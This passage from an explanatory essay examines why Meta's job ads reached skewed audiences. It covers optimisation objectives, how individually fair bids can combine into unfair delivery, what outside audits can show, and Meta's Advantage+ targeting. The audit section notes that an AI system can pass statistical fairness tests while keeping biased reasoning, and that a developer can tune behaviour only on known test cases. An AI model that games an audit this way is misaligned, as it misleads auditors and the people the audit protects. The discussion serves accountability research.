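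This account explains part of the skew well, but not the part that remained when advertisers chose reach, because those advertisers had not asked for likely clickers. It also leaves out that Meta's settings for job ads gave employers no way to ask for balance, so the fact that an employer didn't ask is weak evidence of indifference.

This account is closer to the proxy explanation than it seems. In both, the software optimised for clicks, and the employer wanted more than clicks. They differ over whether the employer is at fault for choosing an incomplete goal or the platform is at fault for accepting only incomplete ones, and more data about the software would not settle that question.

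### A neutral job ad and a neutral shopping ad

A skew can also arise when every objective is acceptable by itself. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied systems made of parts that each satisfy individual fairness, which requires treating similar people similarly. People count as similar for a job ad if they are equally qualified, and for a shopping ad if they are equally interested in the goods.

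Imagine a man and a woman who are equally qualified for a job. The employer follows the same rule for both and bids for each of them 80% of the time. A shop selling household goods bids according to how likely people are to buy, without considering gender. This woman is a likelier customer than this man, so the shop bids for her 60% of the time and for him 20%. The shop's bid is higher, so it wins whenever both bid. If the two advertisers decide independently, the chance that someone sees the job ad is

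**(1 − *p*) × *p*′**

where *p* is the chance that the shop bids and *p*′ the chance that the employer does.

| Viewer | Shop bids | Employer bids | Viewer sees the job ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 60% | 80% | 40% × 80% = 32% |
| Man | 20% | 80% | 80% × 80% = 64% |

The man is twice as likely to see the job ad, although neither advertiser treated similar people differently for its own purpose. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks whose standards of similarity are not trivial, there are rules that are fair separately but unfair in competition, however the platform chooses between two ads competing for the same slot. Not every pair of fair rules has this effect. If the shop had bid equally often for both people, they would have been equally likely to see the job ad.

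*Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) shows that letting the highest bid win can make ad delivery more discriminatory, because it magnifies slight differences in bids even when every advertiser's bids are non-discriminatory.

Dwork and Ilvento offer a simple repair. The platform first picks one of the two advertisers at random, and only that advertiser's rule then decides whether the person sees its ad. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, the man and the woman each see the job ad 40% of the time. But the repair leaves more slots empty. In the example, the two ads together fill 60% of the slots, down from 88%.

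A more obvious repair is for the employer to bid more for women, but this can hide the exclusion of new mothers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are qualified for a job, and 40 of the women are new mothers. Shops bid so much for the new mothers that the employer never reaches them. The job ad reaches 60 of the men and 36 of the other 60 women. If the employer raises its bids for women until the ad reaches all 60 of these women, half the audience is female, but still no new mother sees the ad. The employer may not be allowed to collect the data that would reveal this.

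Competition from ads like the shopping ad can skew an audience through price, as in Lambrecht and Tucker's study. It does not explain most of the gap between paired ads, because both ads in a pair face the same competitors.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

| Explanation | What would favour it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The objective omitted something the employer wanted | Employers who see the trade-off give up clicks for balance | A state agency aimed for balance and tested a costlier split campaign to get it, but there is no comparable study of employers |
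| The optimiser did what the settings specified | Balanced delivery produces fewer clicks for the same money, and the skew ends when employers choose reach | The skew shrank under reach, but most of it remained |
| Competition between neutral ads | The skew ends when rivals value men and women equally | Larger budgets reduced the skew, but content skewed delivery even with equal rivals |

No row is decisive, and several causes can operate in one campaign. The success of VRS does not help distinguish them, because raising a bid for women can offset either a low predicted response or high rival bids. Meta could learn much more by using its own records, which outsiders lack, to recalculate past auctions, once with equal predicted responses for men and women and once with equal rival bids. The change that removed more of the skew would point to the larger cause.

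### What outside audits can detect

An auditor can detect a skew without knowing what the software was optimising. The auditor needs only a baseline and the audience totals, and none of the researchers who found skews on Facebook from outside had seen its code. This helps when no party's instructions mention the result, because the auditor can still notice that women were missing from the audience.

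The method finds only differences in traits that somebody measured. An audit by gender would pass the campaign that reached no mothers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system can pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the system's behaviour only on the test cases.

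An auditor with black-box access can choose a system's inputs and observe its outputs, but cannot see inside it. Casper and colleagues argue that such access rarely reveals causes, because the auditor cannot study the system's parts separately. Outside ad auditors have even less control. They choose the ad and the audience, but not the rival bids or who is online, and they see only totals. The experiment with near-transparent pictures is an exception, because it ruled out viewers' reactions to the test ads as a cause. But it depended on a quirk in how Facebook processed images, and few causes are so easy to isolate.

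Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give black-box testing more credit and consider it the minimum any auditor should have, because its results can be attributed to the system itself and the same test still works after the company changes its software. They also compare an audit to a statistical test in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If auditors presume that delivery is even-handed, they bear the burden of showing a skew. The Dutch equality body in effect moved that burden to Meta once the test ads had shown a difference.

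Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot show what developers intended, and that some audits need more access, though often not to the whole development process. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have access to the system's internal workings and to what they call outside-the-box information, such as design documents, training data and the company's own test results.

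Establishing whether the optimiser departed from instructions depends largely on this outside information, because the instructions don't appear in its outputs. Access to the prediction model could show that it gives women lower scores for warehouse ads, but only documents could show whether managers had asked for balance, or had seen the skew and accepted it. Casper and colleagues describe a system for protecting trade secrets in which auditors develop their tests on a mock version of a model and its data, then submit them to run on the real one. They also suggest having auditors work under supervision at the company's offices.

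### When the platform chooses the audience

All these comparisons assume that the advertiser gave fairly detailed instructions, but Meta's Advantage+ tools require less detail. According to Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads*, a campaign counts as Advantage+ when the advertiser leaves all ad positions open, sets one budget for the whole campaign, and uses automated or sufficiently loose audience settings. In early 2026, Meta was still extending the audience tools to housing, job and financial ads.

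According to Meta's *Advantage+ audience* guide, updated in June 2026, the tool widens the pool of people the delivery system can search. Only location, minimum age, language and lists of people to exclude remain firm limits. In the guide's example, an advertiser enters an age range of 25 to 35, but the maximum age stays at 65. Gender can also be a suggestion rather than a limit. For new ad sets created through Meta's programming interface, the tool is on by default if the advertiser leaves the main audience settings alone or marks them as flexible.

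Meta's *Advantage Targeting* page says that for some goals, the company always turns on expansion beyond the interests an advertiser selects, if this brings cheaper results. These goals include clicks, landing page views and offsite conversions, but not reach. Choosing one of them can therefore also widen the audience beyond the one the advertiser selected.

Such tools change what an auditor can treat as stated intent. Delivery outside a strict audience setting plainly departs from the advertiser's instructions. A suggestion is weaker evidence of intent, because the advertiser has accepted in advance that the software may go beyond it. A default is weaker still, since an employer may never have noticed it. This makes it easier for a platform to argue that its optimiser did what the advertiser asked, but the argument also means less, because an employer who specified only a city, a budget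 and a wish for clicks gave few instructions that the optimiser could violate.

The change matters less for gender in job ads, where Meta already requires advertisers to include everyone, than for advertisers who can choose whom to target. It also complicates audits that infer race from location, because an ad that spreads beyond the uploaded list reaches viewers whose race the auditor cannot infer. The auditor therefore has to switch expansion off, so the test no longer represents campaigns that leave it on.

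The three settings that define an Advantage+ campaign do not cover the ad's words and pictures. If a platform chose those too, it would control the part of the ad that affected delivery most in Ali and colleagues' experiments. Auditors comparing two ads could no longer assume that the employer chose the picture. An employer who wanted a balanced audience would have to record this outside the campaign settings, in a contract or a recruitment policy, where an auditor could find it but the optimiser could not use it.
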